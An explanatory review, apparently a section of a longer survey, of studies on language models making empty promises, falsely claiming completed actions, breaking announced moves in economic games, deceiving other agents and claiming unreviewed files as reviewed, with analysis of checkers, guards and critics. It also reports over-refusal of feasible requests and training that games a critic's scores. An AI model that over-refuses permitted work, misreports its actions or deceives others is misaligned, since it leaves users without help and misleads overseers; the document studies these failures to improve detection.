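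With no tools and no facts about the runtime, the general helper failed in 45.9 per cent of replies. It made an empty promise in 37.2 per cent and falsely claimed to have completed an action in 8.7 per cent. Most of the other replies were honest deferrals. The failure rate ranged from 35.5 per cent for Qwen to 59.7 per cent for Ministral.

Adding a tool removed the promises that the tool could fulfil and left the rest. The last two columns of the next table give empty promises as a share of all promises that didn't wait for the user's next message.

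| Tools | Failed replies (per cent) | Empty, temporal (per cent) | Empty, capability (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 54.8 | 43.9 |
| Scheduler | 14.8 | 0.2 | 32.1 |
| Memory | 28.8 | 59.5 | 3.8 |
| Tickets | 23.7 | 27.1 | 28.9 |

Agentive failures were rare for the general helper but made up 27.3 per cent of the support agent's promises when it had no tools. An assistant that speaks for a company apparently tends to make promises on its colleagues' behalf.

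The models that were careful without tools weren't the best at using them. Llama failed in half of its replies without tools, but with a scheduler it backed 77.1 per cent of replies with the right call and hardly ever over-refused. Qwen deferred more often without tools, but also turned down 15 per cent of the requests it could have fulfilled with the scheduler. A model can therefore have a low failure rate because it declines requests in general, without distinguishing which ones the deployment allows it to fulfil.

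### A frontier model that asks first

GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger commercial model, made no false action claims in any condition. Without tools, it failed in only 4.4 per cent of replies, and in 81.6 per cent it said openly that it couldn't do what the user wanted. A case in *AgentAbstain* (2026) offers a little independent support for this tendency in frontier models. The instructions required a verification tool that wasn't available. Claude Opus 4.7 named the missing tool and offered the user three options, GPT-5.5 said the tool was unavailable, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to proceed.

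The figure of 4.4 per cent is less certain than the others because GPT-6.1 Sol also powered the detector and the response judge, so it judged its own replies. The human annotators labelled only replies from the open-weight models. Experiments on other tasks have found that models rate their own answers more favourably than others. If that happened here, the true failure rate is higher. An honest refusal is easy to recognise, so the rate probably isn't ten times higher, but this test can't rule out, say, 8 per cent.

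When given a scheduler, GPT-6.1 Sol backed only 34.8 per cent of its replies with a call, compared with 54.8 per cent for the open-weight models. Another 36.5 per cent of its replies were labelled "other", mostly because the model asked a question before acting. A question such as "What time tomorrow?" may be the best reply, but the test ends before the user answers, so we don't know whether the model would then have set the reminder.

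The same kind of question complicates the count of unanchored promises. The open-weight models made no scheduler call for 16.4 per cent of the feasible promises that needed one. More than half of these promises were in replies that mainly asked the user for a missing detail. Leaving those out reduces the figure to 7.6 per cent.

### Facts, instructions and rewriting

Tang and colleagues compared three fixes on the open-weight models. The simplest was to add the paragraph of facts about the runtime to the model's instructions. The second was a capability card, which also instructed the model to call the right tool immediately, never promise an action without a call, and say plainly when no tool could help. The third was the guard, which ran the checker on each finished reply and had the same model rewrite any that failed.

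| Change in percentage points | Facts | Card | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, no tools | −20.9 | −40.6 | −42.5 |
| Failures, scheduler | −0.1 | −4.4 | −12.5 |
| Unanchored promises, scheduler | +6.4 | +0.7 | −5.6 |
| Over-refusal, scheduler | +1.9 | +8.8 | +0.8 |

The facts helped a great deal when the assistant had no way to act later, but on average they didn't help when it had a scheduler. A model told that it can't act between messages has a reason to stop promising reminders, but the paragraph doesn't include an instruction for a model with a scheduler to call the reminder tool. The apparent rise in unanchored promises is within the margin of error.

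The card nearly matched the guard when the models had no tools. When they had a scheduler, the card made them turn down many reminders they could have set. This problem can't occur without tools, because the assistant can't fulfil any of the requests.

Results from other studies differ on how much instructions help. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents made up a value or an excuse in 10 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut this roughly tenfold. But *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), which tested 11 models on tasks with obstacles such as broken tools, found that prompts only slightly reduced behaviour such as guessing results and fabricating files. The sentence that worked in the 2026 study gave the agent a definite way to report the problem. The capability card also does this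 for impossible requests, which may be why it worked so well without tools.

Reminders account for little of the guard's 12.5-point gain with a scheduler. A breakdown across the general helper and the support agent shows where the failures occurred.

| Request, with a scheduler available | Failures before (per cent) | Failures with the guard (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 3 | 1 |
| Monitoring | 6 | 2 |
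| Later delivery | 4 | 0 |
| Callback | 14 | 2 |
| Remembering for next time | 62 | 8 |

Weighted by the number of requests, about two thirds of the failures and about the same share of the guard's improvement came from requests to remember something, which a scheduler can't do. The three kinds of request that a scheduler does serve had few failures to remove.

### An honest reply without a reminder

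Suppose the assistant has a scheduler, answers "I'll remind you at nine tomorrow", and makes no tool call. The guard flags the reply as unanchored. The rewriting model receives the user's message, the draft, a description of the assistant's abilities and a record of the turn's tool calls. It might return "I haven't set a reminder for this, so please set an alarm on your phone." The user now knows to make other arrangements, but the assistant still hasn't set the reminder, even though it could have.

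The guard changes only the text of a reply, so it can't make the missing tool call. The rewriting model's instructions also forbid it to offer any later action that a tool call hasn't already set up. If it follows them strictly, it can't write "Say yes and I'll set the reminder", although the assistant could set the reminder as soon as the user replied.

When the assistant had a memory tool, the guard raised over-refusal by 5 percentage points. The only requests the assistant could fulfil were the 50 to remember something, so across four models the increase amounts to ten of 200 replies. In some of these, the model had probably claimed to save a preference without doing so, and the rewriting model then told the user that it couldn't remember things. That would also be false, since the assistant could have used its memory tool.

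A better guard could return an unanchored promise to the assistant with an instruction to call one of the tools that would anchor it, which the rules already list. Tang and colleagues did not test this. It would also make false alarms more harmful, because a needless rewrite usually does little damage, but a needless tool call could create a reminder that nobody wanted or send a second ticket to the support team.

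Even a successful call may not match the promise. The checker only tests whether the assistant called one of the right tools, so "I'll remind you at nine in the morning" passes if the assistant sets the reminder for nine at night. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to email a new employee the staff handbook. The agent wrote in the email that the handbook was attached, but its tool call contained no attachment. A check for an email call would have passed it.

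### The checker that scored its own guard

Two annotators labelled 300 replies, 100 of which were labelled by both. They agreed almost perfectly on the outcome. Against these labels, the checker had a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.69 on failures. Its typical mistake was to label a reply as an empty promise when the annotators saw an honest deferral or a question.

If about 31 per cent of the flagged replies were fine, the failure rate without tools was 31.5 per cent rather than the headline 45.9. The lower figure looks more like an estimate than a lower bound, which is what Tang and colleagues call it because it leaves out failures that the checker missed. Each of their lower bounds is about 0.69 times the measured rate, so they seem to have applied the precision from the whole labelled sample to the condition without tools, where precision could be higher or lower.

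They also argue that the errors affect the level of the failure rates but not the differences between fixes, since every comparison uses the same checker. This is doubtful for the guard, because the same checker chose the replies to rewrite and then scored the results. Consistent with this, the guard rewrote 29.2 per cent of replies, exactly the average failure rate that the checker had measured across the five sets of tools.

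The same checker triggers the guard's rewrites and does the final count of failures, so both its false alarms and its misses make the guard look better. When it wrongly flags a good reply, the guard has the reply rewritten, the checker passes the new version, and the result counts as a failure removed. When it misses a bad reply, the guard leaves the reply alone, and the checker misses it again in the final count.

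The labels allow a rough correction for the checker's errors. Out of 1,000 replies without tools, the checker flagged 459. At a precision of 0.69, about 315 of these were real failures, and at a recall of 0.92 it missed another 27. After rewriting, it flagged only 34. If its precision is the same on rewritten replies, about 23 of these are real failures, and adding the 27 it missed gives about 50. The real failure rate would then have fallen from about 34 to 5 per cent, a drop of 29 points, compared with 42.5 points for the flagged rate.

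That would still be a large improvement, but it assumes that the checker is as accurate on rewritten replies as on original ones. No human seems to have tested this, since the annotators' sample came only from the 23,440 original replies. A rewriting model could turn "I'll remember that" into "That's good to know for next time", and the detector might miss it even if a user still took it as a promise. The detector found a promise in only 69 per cent of the replies where the annotators found one, so it could well overlook softer wording.

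The guard may cause less distortion than when Nie and colleagues reranked BlenderBot's drafts, because it asks for a single rewrite and accepts whatever comes back, rather than picking the best-scoring draft from many. The only way to find out is to have people label a sample of rewritten replies mixed with originals, without telling them which are which.

Until then, the guard's lead without tools, 42.5 points to the capability card's 40.6, is too small to mean much. With a scheduler, the lead is 8 points. If the card left every false alarm in place, false alarms could account for more than half of that lead, but probably not all of it.

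The guard was also expensive for the size of the models it supervised. It ran GPT-6.1 Sol at least twice on every reply, once as detector and once as response judge, to supervise models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. By the checker's count, the guarded models failed in 3.4 per cent of replies without tools, about as often as GPT-6.1 Sol did with no guard. A company that can afford the guard might do better to have GPT-6.1 Sol write the replies. The guard would make more sense with a small, cheap checker, but nobody has measured how well one would work.

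### How common such promises are in use

The failure rate depends heavily on the mix of requests. Tang and colleagues wrote more than half of theirs (153 of 293) from templates, including nearly all of the requests to remember something, because they couldn't find enough real examples in some categories. Without tools, and averaged over the two roles, the models failed on 51.7 per cent of the templated requests, 26.2 per cent of those from a collection of commands to voice assistants, and 12 per cent of those from customer support. The templated requests were harder because they filled the categories in which models promise most, not because of their wording. In one of those categories, requests to remember something, 82 per cent of replies failed.

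Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that tests of this kind reveal little about how often failures occur in use, because the prompts come from situations chosen for their tendency to cause failures. The researchers instead take a representative sample of real conversations with an earlier model, remove the last reply, and have the new model write another. For the GPT-5 series, the resulting forecasts of various kinds of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. Like the test of empty promises, the method generates only one new reply per conversation, but the earlier turns are real.

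Rates in real traffic are much lower. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6 per cent of production traffic. That figure covers several kinds of deception, including false claims to be working in the background, so it is only an upper limit on the rate of such claims.

Tang and colleagues looked for empty promises in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, when the assistants had no tools. Their checker flagged 2.7 per 1,000 replies. People confirmed only 7 of the 49 they reviewed, which lowers the estimate to about 0.4 per 1,000. Users rarely asked these assistants to do anything later, but may ask more often now that assistants have schedulers and memories.

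The detector's low precision matters more for the guard than for the estimate. In most of the false alarms, the promise was part of a story, email or role-play that the user had asked for, or the assistant was only describing what it was about to do in the same reply. The detector flagged these cases even though its instructions exclude them. A guard in ordinary chat would send such replies back with instructions to remove the promise, which might cut a story character's promise to come home.

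## Promises that language models could keep and break

The guard that Tang and colleagues built catches promises an assistant could never have kept. If the assistant has the right tools, its configuration doesn't show whether it will use them, so a critic needs other evidence that a promise is insincere. Five experiments from 2026 measured how often language models break promises or mislead others. None of them ran a critic on the messages, so the estimates below of what a critic would catch are calculated from their published results.

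### Moves that the experimenters announced

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models play six games from economics. Each player publicly announces a move, then privately chooses one. The two may differ, and there is no penalty if they do.

The experimenters tested one model at a time. They told it the rules, its own announcement and everyone else's, and instructed it to maximise its payout. They assigned the model's announcement instead of letting it write one, so that they could test every combination and give each model the same ones. On average, the models chose a different move from the one announced in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

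Shi and colleagues sort these deviations by their effect on the player and on the group, assuming that everyone else does what they announced:

- **Win-win.** The player gains and the group doesn't lose.
- **Selfish.** The player gains and the group loses.
- **Altruistic.** The player doesn't gain, but the group does.
- **Sabotaging.** Neither the player nor the group gains.

In one game, three people may each take up to five fish from a lake. If they take nine or fewer in total, they keep their catch. If they take more, the lake collapses and they all get nothing. The measure of the group's welfare is whether the lake survives. The first two rows of the table come from the paper's worked example, and the other two apply the same rules to different announcements.

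| Player announces | Other two announce, in total | Player takes | Payoff if honest | Payoff after deviating | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Win-win |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Altruistic |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | Win-win |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Sabotaging |

The difference between the two win-win deviations matters for a critic. In the first row, keeping the promise would destroy the lake, so the other players would gladly release the player from it. In the third row, the player takes five times what it announced, and the others lose nothing only because they didn't rely on the promise. If they had taken four fish each, as the promise would have allowed, the lake would have collapsed.

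A selfish deviation is impossible in this game, since a player who makes the lake collapse also gets nothing. (The paper lists the game as allowing all four kinds of deviation, but the payoffs it gives rule this one out.) A selfish deviation is possible in the dinner game, where five diners split a bill equally. A cheap dish costs $2 and is worth $5 to the person eating it, and an expensive one costs $8 and is worth $10. If all five order the cheap dish, each comes out $3 ahead. If one orders the expensive dish instead, that diner comes out $6.80 ahead and the others only $1.80 each.

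When each type of deviation was available, the models made win-win deviations 72.9 per cent of the time, selfish ones 38.4 per cent, altruistic ones 27.7 per cent and sabotaging ones 19.3 per cent.

The overall rate of 56.6 per cent depends heavily on which announcements the experimenters assigned. In a game about contributing up to five tokens to a shared pool, a player always earns most by contributing none. One in six assigned announcements is to contribute none, so a player that never contributes will deviate from its announcement in the other five sixths of scenarios, or 83 per cent. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B had exactly this rate. The study therefore shows how little weight models give to announcements assigned to them when they are instructed to maximise a payoff, but not how often they would make false promises of their own.

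Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 deviations. The reasoning never acknowledged a change from the announcement in 54 per cent of cases, acknowledged it in neutral terms such as "reconsidering" in 30 per cent, and named the breach outright or discussed it strategically in 16 per cent. The share without any acknowledgement ranged from 21 per cent for Qwen3-235B to 89 per cent for GPT-5-nano. They conclude that most of the models break promises without any stated awareness of doing so, but their detailed scores support this for only four of the nine. The figures may also understate how often the models noticed a change, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning and some companies filter the reasoning they release.

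### Plans written before the announcement

In the team's second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote their own announcements. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick played ten rounds of the same six games in groups of five. At the start of each round, each player privately wrote down the move it planned to make and what it would tell the others. The players then made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, before choosing their moves.

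In groups of a single model, the rate of broken announcements depended as much on the game as on the model. Claude broke none of its announcements in a game that rewards everyone according to the lowest effort in the group, but 61.9 per cent in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where someone has to accept a lower payoff so that the rest benefit. Llama broke 98.6 per cent in a game about whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when less than half full.

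Most of the broken announcements already differed from the model's private plan. The share was above 90 per cent in the games with the most deception, such as the dinner game for GPT-5.2 and Llama. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where the share was 4.5 per cent.

The two studies measured different things, so this result may not conflict with the first study's finding that models often broke promises without acknowledging it. In the second study, a breach counts as planned if the model plans "expensive" but announces "cheap", even if it never calls this a lie. In the first, the judge looked for an acknowledgement in a short explanation, and the model had no chance to plan the announcement. A model that reasons mainly about payoffs could produce both results by planning the most profitable move, announcing something that sounds cooperative, and later explaining its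 choice without mentioning the announcement.

The studies also used different models, and the second study's prompt may have encouraged insincerity. It asked the player what it would do and then, separately, what it would say.

A critic should therefore compare the agent's planned move with the one it announced. Searching the agent's reasoning for explicit mentions of strategy or of breaking promises would have found only about one in six breaches in the one-shot games.

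### What a check against the plan would catch

Suppose a critic had flagged every announcement that differed from the player's plan. The shares below are averages of Shi and colleagues' results over the 18 combinations of model and game.

| Plan and announcement | Final move | Share of announcements (per cent) | Critic's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Keeps the announcement | 47.2 | Correctly passes |
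| Different | Keeps the announcement | 4.2 | False alarm |
| Same | Breaks the announcement | 10.0 | Miss |
| Different | Breaks the announcement | 38.6 | Correctly flags |

The critic would have had a recall of 79 per cent and a precision of 90 per cent, and it would have raised every flag before the other players read the message. A critic without access to the plan would have had to wait until the promise was broken, and by then the other players had chosen their moves.

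The averages conceal large differences, however.

| Model and game | Announcements broken (per cent) | Recall of the plan check (per cent) | Precision (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, bar | 98.6 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, dinner | 96.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Claude, bar | 36.6 | 74 | 55 |
| GPT-5.2, bar | 49.3 | 32 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2 | 4.5 | 7 |

The check works almost perfectly in games where players lie almost all the time, but a critic that flagged every announcement would do nearly as well there. It is least useful in the Volunteer's Dilemma, the last row. In that game, a volunteer gets nothing and everyone else gets $1, but if nobody volunteers, they all lose $5. A player might plan to volunteer, hear two others offer, and announce that it won't. This announcement differs from its plan, but it is honest, and the player sticks to it. Shi and colleagues label such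 cases as intended deception, although some are probably sensible responses to what the others said.

Asking for a new plan immediately before each announcement would remove many of these false alarms. It wouldn't prevent the misses, because a player can also change its plan after its own announcement, in response to those of the remaining players. Cicero similarly broke sincere promises when it replanned.

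As with Cicero, catching these breaches requires a second check that compares the chosen action with the commitment store. The company that operates the agent can run this check before the action takes effect, but a critic working for one of the other players can't.

The other players can still learn from earlier breaches. Llama broke between 95 and 100 per cent of its announcements in every round of the bar game, so after one round nobody had reason to believe it. But a record can quickly become outdated. In the dinner game, Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round and only 6 per cent in the second. A critic relying on the first round would have wrongly flagged nearly all of the announcements in the second.

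Claude mostly stopped claiming that it would order the cheap dish, but it kept ordering the expensive one, so it was no more cooperative and its average payoff stayed at $2. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, while their payoffs stayed the same. Llama earned $2.99 a round while breaking 98.4 per cent of its announcements, because it announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. A critic that enforced honest announcements would have made the players easier to predict, but not necessarily better off.

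Broken announcements most harmed the players who believed them. A single Llama player among four Claude players earned $0.02 per round on average, while the Claude players earned $2.62. Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments and Claude treating them as non-binding. But when two Llama players faced three GPT-5.2 players, the Llama players earned $2.85 more.

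### Whether a stated plan predicts the action

A critic that relies on plans assumes that the agent will follow them. Wang (2026) tested part of this assumption in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, using language models that played poker. Each reply contained reasoning, a labelled decision (such as "call" or "raise"), and the action in a format the game program could carry out. The action contradicted the labelled decision in 0.7 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

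Without the labelled line, the models would have seemed much less reliable. When a program inferred the decision from phrases in the reasoning, such as "should raise", it found contradictions in 26.4 per cent of Haiku's replies and 22.0 per cent of Gemini's. Most of these were the program's errors. Replies such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mention two actions, and the program often picked the wrong one.

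The same problem may affect one of the examples in the one-shot study. Qwen3-30B announced that it would catch no fish, and its explanation supported keeping the promise and ended "Thus, 0 is optimal", but the recorded catch was five. Either the model acted against its own conclusion or its answer was misread, and the published text doesn't show which.

Reasoning is also a poor guide to the decision. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 0.42 and the share of the pot it had to pay at 0.167. It restated a rule to raise whenever the first number exceeds the second by more than 0.05, but then only called because the hand seemed marginal. A critic that worked out the plan from the reasoning would have expected a raise. Haiku misapplied its own rule like this in 11 per cent of decisions and DeepSeek in 3 per cent. When Haiku did so, it chose the more cautious action 99.5 per cent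 of the time. An agent should therefore state its plan in a separate, machine-readable field for the critic to use.

In the poker experiment, the decision and the action were in the same reply, so it can't show whether a plan lasts over time. The repeated games are a better test. Averaged over the 18 combinations, the final move differed from the private plan in about 14 per cent of cases, although the prompt reminded each player of its plan before it moved. For GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, the figure was 46 per cent, hardly better than guessing between the two possible moves. The models and tasks were different, so the gap between 1 and 14 per cent doesn't precisely measure the effect of waiting. But an agent's plan is evidently much less reliable once other agents have had a chance to respond.

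### Pledges and reports in assistant work

Assistants agree to follow rules, though they rarely announce moves in a game. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models as company assistants in 12 regulated fields. They first asked the assistant how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then gave it a multiple-choice dilemma and challenged its answer.

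Another language model rated the strength of each pledge from 1 to 5, and every pledge scored at least 4. After the challenge, Gemma 4 31B still broke policy in 2.9 per cent of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 5.5 per cent and GLM-5.3-Flash in 6.2 per cent. These rates are far lower than those in the games, probably in part because the assistants were instructed to follow the rules, while the players were instructed to maximise a payoff.

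Since every assistant made the same strong pledge, the pledge couldn't help a critic predict which runs would end in a breach. It didn't reflect changes in behaviour either. The assistants normally received a short persona and some invented memories of resisting pressure. Without these, Gemma still made strong pledges but broke policy about three times as often (8.8 per cent).

A critic could still record the pledge and compare each later choice with the policy. This is harder than comparing two moves in a game, because the critic has to work out which choices the policy allows. In the experiment, the benchmark supplied the correct answers. The critic would need to check the assistant's tool calls as well as its words. Kang and colleagues cite research on six frontier models in which safe behaviour in text did not carry over to tool calls.

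Agents can also claim to have done more work than they did. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Smyth and colleagues in which agents had to review a set of files. The agents skipped some of the files in most runs, and in most of those runs they either claimed to have reviewed everything or concealed the omission.

Such claims should be easier to catch than insincere promises, because the work is over when the agent reports on it. A critic can compare the report with a log of the files the agent opened before the report goes out, without knowing the agent's plans. The log is limited evidence, since an agent can open a file and ignore most of it.

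### Deception without a broken promise

Casey and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which agents misled each other without making many promises. Four agents choose among four rooms. Three contain food, which is worth more to an agent that doesn't have to share it, and the fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses a point. One agent knows which one it is, and the others don't know that anyone does. The agents discuss where to go and then publicly commit to a room.

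Eight frontier models took turns as the informed agent in 392 runs. Casey and colleagues classified 73 per cent of the runs as deceptive, using a broad definition that includes withholding the information. In nearly all of these, the informed agent either suggested that another agent take the death room or kept quiet while someone else planned to enter it. It broke an offer to take the death room itself in only three runs, and made a false statement about a room or its own knowledge in only one. Each run received one label, so some of the other runs could also have contained a broken offer.

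A critic that compared promises with actions would therefore have missed almost all of this deception. "You take the north room" contains no claim or promise, so it can't contradict a commitment store. A critic could object to it only by knowing what the speaker knows about the room and judging that the suggestion would harm the listener. A critic that only compared promises with actions would also miss the informed agent's silence, as it would have missed Cicero's.

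In another version of the game, Casey and colleagues told all four agents that one of them knew the location of the death room. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 90 per cent of its runs in the original version and in none here. But the number of runs classified as deceptive because of a false statement rose from one to 42, and in 39 of these the informed agent denied knowing the location when asked. Unlike silence or a misleading suggestion, such a denial contradicts the agent's instructions, so a critic that can read those instructions could block it.

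Casey and colleagues also tried two ways to make the informed agent more honest, using the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. The unmodified model was deceptive in 86 per cent of 49 runs. Shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with honest answers reduced this to zero at the strongest setting, and a form of honesty training reduced it to 6 per cent. Both methods change the speaker instead of checking its messages, so they can also prevent deception by silence.

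## Training a speaker on a critic's scores

Developers can also use a consistency critic to change the speaker itself, as honesty training changed Qwen3.6-27B. Once they have trained the speaker to avoid statements that the critic scores poorly, they can run it without the critic.

### Lowering the probability of a contradiction

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, did this with labelled examples. A language model normally learns by raising the probability of sentences that people wrote. Li and colleagues added a second term, the unlikelihood loss, which lowers the probability of contradictory sentences. In simplified form, training minimises

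L = −Σ ln p(w⁺) − α Σ ln(1 − p(w⁻)).

Here w⁺ runs over the words of acceptable replies and w⁻ over the words of contradictory ones. Each p is the probability the model assigns to a word given the text before it, and α sets the weight of the second term.

Suppose the scheduling assistant has said "Tom is free all Thursday afternoon", and the contradictory reply is "Tom is busy on Thursday". If the model gives "busy" a probability of 0.6, the word adds −ln 0.4, or 0.92, to the second sum. At a probability of 0.1 it adds 0.11, and at 0.01 only 0.01. The more likely the model is to write a contradiction, the larger the penalty. The penalty also applies to "Tom" and "Thursday", which don't cause the contradiction, so training needs enough acceptable sentences to keep the model from avoiding those words.

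The labels came from Dialogue NLI, the collection of sentence pairs used to train early contradiction classifiers. Li and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a sentence's words. After a speaker said "I do not like running though", the ordinary model gave the contradictory "I love running" a perplexity of 25.5 and the compatible "I despise running" a perplexity of 29.9, so it rated the contradiction as slightly more probable. After unlikelihood training, the perplexity of the contradiction was 226.9 and that of the compatible sentence was 9.4.

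They also checked how often the model gave a compatible reply a lower perplexity than a contradictory one.

| Compatible reply | Before (per cent) | After (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the earlier sentence | 72 | 96 |
| Neutral towards the earlier sentence | 18 | 78 |
| Neutral, within a full conversation | 36.8 | 69.8 |

The figures before training were probably low because a contradiction often repeats most of the sentence it contradicts. Training made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary conversation, with perplexity rising from 11.4 to about 11.9.

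These results all measure probability on sentences from the same collection as the training data. Li and colleagues asked people to compare only the models trained against repetition and overused words. The results therefore don't show that someone talking to the model would encounter fewer contradictions.

### Scoring a speaker's own lines

Unlikelihood training needs examples of contradictions, which may not resemble the ones a model produces. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own lines, a critic scores them, and training raises the probability of lines that score better than expected.

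In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used this method on models that play a therapy patient, a student or a chat partner. Developers use such simulated people to train and test other agents. A simulated patient is of little use if its depression lifts after one kind remark, and Abdulhai and colleagues say this failure is common.

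Their critic is Llama 3.1 70B. Its verdict J is 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if they aren't. With P for the persona and r₁ to r_T for the speaker's lines, they define three scores:

- **Prompt-to-line** compares each line with the persona: (1/T) Σ J(P, rₜ).
- **Line-to-line** compares each line with the speaker's earlier ones: (1/(T − 1)) Σ min J(rᵢ, rₜ), where the minimum is over all i < t. One conflict is enough for a line to fail.
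- **Q&A** compares answers with the persona. The critic writes five multiple-choice questions about the persona, the speaker answers them in separate calls as the conversation proceeds, and the score is the share of correct answers.

One of their conversations shows how the scores can differ. Deborah's persona lives in West Virginia, but when her partner praises the parks of "the Duluth area", she copies the sentence almost word for word in three successive lines. The critic accepted her first two lines and rejected the three about Duluth, so her prompt-to-line score was 0.4. The repetition shouldn't lower a line-to-line score, because those three lines agree with one another. Abdulhai and colleagues saw the same pattern on a larger scale when two of their three untrained models drifted from their personas as conversations grew longer, while their line-to-line scores rose.

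They therefore used only the prompt-to-line verdict as the reward, with one score per line. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations between language models, then applied proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can move the model. For comparison, they tested fine-tuning alone and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from stored lines marked desirable or undesirable.

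| Prompt-to-line score | Untrained | Fine-tuning | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

Abdulhai and colleagues say that their method cuts inconsistency by over 55 per cent. That number appears to be the relative rise in the consistency score for open conversation (58.5 per cent), not the fall in inconsistency. The share of lines that the critic judged inconsistent fell by a larger proportion, from 38.1 to 1.9 per cent in open conversation, from 17.6 to 0.6 per cent for the student, and from 34.3 to 9.6 per cent for the patient.

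Fine-tuning alone did just as well as reinforcement learning in open conversation, but reinforcement learning did better for the student and the patient. The patient's score still fell from 0.953 in conversations of 10 lines to 0.877 in those of 60, but the untrained model's score fell further, from 0.738 to 0.571.

### Whether people agreed

The scores in the table come from the same critic that supplied the reward, so they may exaggerate the improvement, as the classifier's scores did for BlenderBot. Abdulhai and colleagues report the trained speakers' consistency only on the score used as the reward.

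Thirty people rated lines for consistency, including 30 lines from trained speakers. On prompt-to-line consistency, the critic agreed with them about 75 per cent of the time for open conversation, 90 per cent for the student and 88 per cent for the patient. Abdulhai and colleagues write that the human ratings support the gains, but they don't compare human scores for the trained speakers with scores for the untrained model. The raters also agreed rather poorly with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their agreement beyond chance is 0.30 in the paper's table but 0.06 in its text.

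Some of the critic's published verdicts are plainly doubtful. One patient, Alex, has severe impostor syndrome, attributes every success to luck and avoids praise. The critic marks Alex's remark to the therapist that "one wrong move and everything will come crashing down" as inconsistent with the persona. It also marks Alex's account of a humble father who played down his own achievements as inconsistent. It accepts the lines in which Alex attributes success to luck and avoids taking credit, which more or less restate the persona.

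The critic gets each line without the therapist's question, which may explain some of these mistakes. A speaker trained on such verdicts would learn to recite its persona description instead of behaving like the person it describes.

### Lines that are safe because they say little

A speaker can also avoid contradictions by making no commitments. A question such as "Which day do you prefer?" can't conflict with any earlier statement. Suppose the critic flags 10 per cent of an assistant's definite statements, rightly or wrongly, and 1 per cent of its questions. If each unflagged line earns a reward of 1 and each flagged line earns 0, a statement earns 0.90 on average and a question 0.99, so training favours questions. Developers could reverse this preference with a bonus for information of more than 0.09 per statement. Cicero's filters also risked favouring bland messages, but they didn't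 change the model that wrote the drafts.

Corrections score even worse. If Dana's assistant has misread Tom's calendar, an honest correction conflicts with its earlier line and earns nothing under the line-to-line score, while repeating the mistake earns full marks. The prompt-to-line score also penalises changes of heart. Another simulated patient, Henry, is a construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes. After several questions from the therapist, he admits, "I'm afraid of getting exposed", and the critic marks this as out of character, though a therapist would probably consider it progress. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise such justified changes.

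They did measure some of the possible side effects. GPT-4o-mini rated ten conversations by the trained speakers in each role.

| Rating after training (per cent) | Open conversation | Student | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 100 | 95 | 85 |
| Informativeness | 72 | 55 | 35 |
| Adaptivity | 72 | 75 | 40 |
| Recovery from errors | 72 | 60 | 50 |

The patient's low scores are what one would expect from a speaker that has become rigid and vague. But there are no ratings of the untrained model for comparison, and a convincing patient with depression may not be very informative. The trained model did about as well as the original on a general test of following instructions, winning 22.5 per cent of its comparisons while the original won 22.9 per cent, but that test doesn't require a model to keep up a conversation.

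*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) gives better evidence that a critic's score can rise while conversation deteriorates. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to predict what a person would say next in everyday dialogues. Another copy of the model scored each prediction on how similar it was to the person's real reply and whether it included all the same information. The scores rose steadily throughout training.

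Two annotators then compared the models' replies with the real ones, without knowing which was which. They preferred the untrained model's reply 36.5 per cent of the time. Replies from models trained on the judge's scores were long and full of needless agreement and detail, and the annotators never preferred them. When Gandhi and colleagues instead trained the model on the real replies, the annotators preferred its reply 47 per cent of the time.

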